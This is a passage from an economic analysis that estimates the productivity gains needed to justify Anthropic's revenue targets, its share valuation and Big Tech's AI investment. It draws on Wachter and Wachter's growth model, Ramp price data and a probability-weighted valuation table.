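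That is plausible but high. Some of the revenue comes from people who use chatbots outside work, and some customers buy AI to improve quality or develop new products rather than to save time. The estimate of time saved may also be too low. But the comparison suggests that the labs' sales are no longer small relative to the measured gains, so further rapid growth in sales would require customers to gain more.

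### What a large company has to save

Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026).

A company with expenses of $10 billion a year, including $3 billion for 20,000 employees, would pay Anthropic less than $10 million a year. To recover that from staff time alone, it would have to save 0.33% of its payroll, or eight minutes per employee in a 40-hour week. Danish chatbot users reported saving about an hour a week in 2023 and 2024, with much weaker models. If everyone at the company saved an hour a week, only about an eighth of that time would have to become useful output to cover the bill.

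If training staff, connecting the AI and checking its work cost three times as much as the AI itself, the company would have to save about half an hour per employee a week. That is harder but still looks achievable for office workers.

The calculation shows that large companies need only a small gain to justify what they spend on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't show that they achieve that gain. A company can afford to waste 0.1% of its expenses on an experiment, and managers may buy AI because competitors have it or because they overestimate its benefits. The expert programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down, and people who make that mistake will keep paying for AI.

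Repeat purchases are better evidence. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies rarely increase spending that much on a failed experiment. But sales would also rise if employees used AI more because they enjoyed it or because managers rewarded them for using it.

Some of Anthropic's revenue also has little to do with productivity in the wider economy. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and any that resell Claude in their own products depend on their own customers' gains. Anthropic attributes 5–7% of revenue to customers who broke its rules or terms of service. Fried reports that outside experts believe much of this comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's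 model.

Many customers pay by usage and have no multi-year contracts, so they can cut back quickly if they stop seeing a benefit. A recession would be a useful test, since companies would look harder at what they get for the money.

### Why the $30 trillion market is so different

Anthropic's reported $30 trillion market, about half of what all the world's workers earn, is 150 times its sales aim.

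If Anthropic collected $30 trillion a year and captured half the benefit, customers would have to gain $60 trillion, or 50% of world output. That far exceeds any measured gain, and exceeds even the 32% increase in US output in Anthropic's most extreme scenario for 2030.

But replacing wages doesn't necessarily add to output. Suppose a company replaces a translator who earns $60,000 with AI that costs $60,000 and produces the same translations. If the translator doesn't find another job, world output stays the same and Anthropic receives the income that used to go to the translator. If the translator moves to work worth $60,000, output rises by that amount, minus whatever the AI's computing could have produced elsewhere. In principle, $30 trillion of revenue at present wages could accompany anything from no extra output to an increase of about 25%.

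In practice, competition would probably push the price of automated work well below the wage. If that price were one fifth of the wage, Anthropic would have to do work worth $150 trillion at present wages to earn $30 trillion. That is two and a half times what all the world's workers earn today. Cheap AI could eventually create that much new demand, but only after transforming the economy.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a growth model to estimate when the entire AI sector's yearly output would first exceed $30 trillion: around 2040 in their fastest scenario, 2055 in the middle one and 2071 in the slowest. They treat the similar figure in SpaceX's S-1 as a ceiling. Most of that figure is an estimate of the entire digital economy, much of which isn't AI.

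### Falling prices

AI prices are already falling quickly. Ramp recorded a 41% drop in the average price of a million tokens, from about $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's head of economics, described the labs as "very deep into an existing price war".

The average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no lab cuts its prices. Many customers switched, and the most advanced models' share of token use fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Monthly AI spending per employee fell by 9.7% among the top 1% of spenders, though Ramp cautioned that this group is small and that August may be an unusual month.

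The price of a token is also different from the price of a finished task. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) points out that one of Anthropic's newer models divides the same text into about 30% more tokens. If the price per token fell 41% but a task took 30% more tokens, the task would be only 23% cheaper. Agents can use many more tokens than chatbots because they work through many steps. But a better model may need fewer attempts.

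Lower prices raise the productivity gain that a revenue target requires. Suppose AI saves a customer $10 on a task and costs $5, so value capture is 50%. If the price falls 41%, the customer pays $2.95 and value capture falls to about 30%. Anthropic would then have to sell 70% more of the same work to earn its $200 billion, and customers would gain about 0.6% of world output instead of 0.33%.

Customers would be better off, but Anthropic would have to provide much more computing for the same revenue. If its costs per task don't fall as fast as its prices, AI could raise productivity a lot and still disappoint the labs' investors.

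### What Anthropic's share price requires

A company's shares are worth what investors expect to receive from its future profits, so with several assumptions we can estimate how much revenue Anthropic needs to justify its valuation.

If investors want a return of 10% a year and Anthropic pays no dividends, its value has to grow from $2.2 trillion now to about $3.2 trillion by the end of 2030. Suppose the company is then worth 25 times its yearly profit and keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, roughly as Alphabet does. It would need a yearly profit of $129 billion and revenue of about $430 billion. If that revenue equals half of what its customers gain from using its products, their gains would have to be about 0.7% of world output.

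That revenue is more than twice Anthropic's reported target. With $200 billion of revenue and the same profit margin, the company would have to be worth 54 times its profit for shareholders to earn their 10%. Investors would pay that much in 2030 only if they expected fast growth to continue well into the next decade. The share price therefore requires a larger productivity gain than the revenue target does, but the gain is still small relative to the world economy.

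In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the yearly return over ten years for an investor who buys at a valuation of $2 trillion, assuming that after next year Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the return is 2.2–4.5%, less than the 5% or so on US government bonds. If it is $193 billion, the return is 11.4–13.9%. Anthropic's estimated run rate was already $80 billion in October, so the low case would mean that growth almost stops. Even if revenue beats the low case, Anthropic may not go on to match Alphabet's best decade.

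### What Big Tech's investment requires

The companies that build data centers are making a larger bet. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $381 billion in 2025. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, of the investment firm Point72, expect the annual total to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. They ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify this spending.

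They start with the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. If AI equipment lasts four years and this spending only replaced what wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to AI's productivity. If productivity becomes *g* times as high, the companies have to replace a quarter of the old equipment, expand the total to *g* times its original size, and then replace a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years:

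total investment = $620 billion × (0.25 + (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × g)

Actual and expected investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives a *g* of about 2.7. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) therefore describes the spending as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Wachter explains that only AI capital has to become 2.7 times as productive, not workers or the whole economy. That sector was about 3% of US output before the boom, so the model's increase in GDP is about 5% by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. She compares this to the information technology boom of the 1990s.

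The 5% follows mostly from the return investors require. Wachter and Wachter assume a return of 15% a year after inflation, and the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year. The companies add about $1.05 trillion of equipment, which has to earn an extra $420 billion a year. The model also assumes that a third of the AI sector's income goes to equipment and the rest to staff and other inputs. The sector's yearly output then has to rise by about $1.26 trillion, which was 5% of US GDP in 2022.

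The required rise in output depends a lot on the assumed income shares. AI labs have few employees for their size and spend heavily on computing. If two thirds of the sector's income went to equipment, output would have to rise by only half as much, or about 2.5% of US GDP.

The 5% depends less on the $155 billion starting point than the 2.7 that people usually quote. Some of the $155 billion went to things like Amazon's warehouses. If half of it had nothing to do with AI and that spending continued unchanged, *g* would be 4.4 instead of 2.7. But it would apply to an AI sector half as large, so the additional output would be the same.

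The paper's larger forecasts, a GDP increase of 20% or 58% by 2030, depend on one or two further jumps in productivity, each as large as the first, as well as the investment data. Wachter and Wachter give each jump a 50% chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. This is reasonable for exploring what might happen, but it isn't evidence that another jump has even odds.

Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* makes the main criticism, which is that the beliefs that would make companies' spending rational may be false. Wachter and Wachter agree that the spending could be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. They also note that companies in a winner-take-all race can each invest as if they will win, and together invest too much.

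The investment isn't independent evidence for the labs' claims either. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's expected 2027 spending partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips. If those labs overestimate demand, that mistake will raise both their commitments and Amazon's spending.

The estimate could also be too low, because the model leaves out the benefits to other industries and assumes that the AI sector keeps what it produces. If the labs captured half of the benefit, the extra $1.26 trillion of AI output would correspond to a gain of about $2.5 trillion for customers, or 2.1% of world output. World output is the better comparison because the five companies sell worldwide.

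### How a small chance can justify a high price

A share price depends on the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be rational even if the company will probably disappoint. Suppose Anthropic has three possible futures, with values already adjusted for the time investors have to wait:

| Outcome | Chance | Value of the company | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
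| AI transforms the economy and Anthropic leads | 10% | $15 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Anthropic becomes an ordinary large technology company | 40% | $1.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Competition removes most of its profits | 50% | $0.2 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

The average is $2.2 trillion, Anthropic's present value. More than two thirds of that value comes from an outcome with a 10% chance, so an investor could consider the price fair while thinking there is a 90% chance of losing money. We therefore can't infer from the price that investors expect AI to transform the economy.

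Actual share returns are this uneven. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, found that about 4% of companies accounted for the US stock market's entire gain over Treasury bills from 1926 to 2016. Wachter told The Capitol Forum that she takes the required productivity increase seriously partly because it is not unusual for a single listed company to triple its productivity, though it would be unusual for so many large ones to do so at once.

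Even the best outcome in the table, a company worth $15 trillion, would require about $2 trillion of revenue at the same profit margin and multiple as before. That is much less than the $30 trillion market. If the company captured 50% of its customers' gains as revenue, those gains would equal 3.3% of world output.

This argument can justify almost any price, because no one can measure the chance of the best outcome accurately enough to choose between 5% and 10%. If it were 5% instead of 10%, and the worst outcome became correspondingly more likely, the average would fall to about $1.5 trillion. Investors may also value the best outcome less than the simple average implies, because it would come when they were already rich, or because governments might tax or control a company that powerful.

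Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of future AI booms, but such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, are about 1% of share prices. If investors require a return of 8% after inflation, dividends have to grow about 7% a year, which implies a 4% yearly chance of another AI boom. But US companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, and counting buybacks would lower the growth needed by a percentage point or more. Investors may also require a return below 8%, which would lower it further.

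### What each claim needs

The table uses today's world output of $120 trillion and assumes 50% value capture unless it gives another basis. At 25% capture, the required gains that depend on revenue would be twice as large. Published estimates of AI's total effect cover about the same range as most of these requirements. The estimates in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) range from a gain of 0.7% over ten years to 6–12% over 10–20 years.

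| Claim | Yearly revenue | Productivity gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| A large customer recovers its Anthropic bill | Less than 0.1% of the customer's expenses | A saving of less than 0.1% of expenses, plus the cost of adopting AI |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's present sales are worth the money | About $120 billion | 0.2% of world output |
| Anthropic reaches its sales aim for 2030 | Nearly $200 billion | 0.33% of world output |
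| Anthropic and OpenAI both reach their aims | About $480 billion | 0.8% of world output |
| Anthropic's shares return 10% a year to 2030 | About $430 billion | 0.7% of world output |
| Big Tech's investment through 2027 pays off | $420 billion to cover the extra equipment, $1.26 trillion in Wachter and Wachter's model | 0.7–2.1% of world output |
| Anthropic collects the whole $30 trillion market | $30 trillion | 50% of world output |
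| Anthropic's extreme growth scenario comes true | Not specified | 32% more US output by 2030 than without AI |
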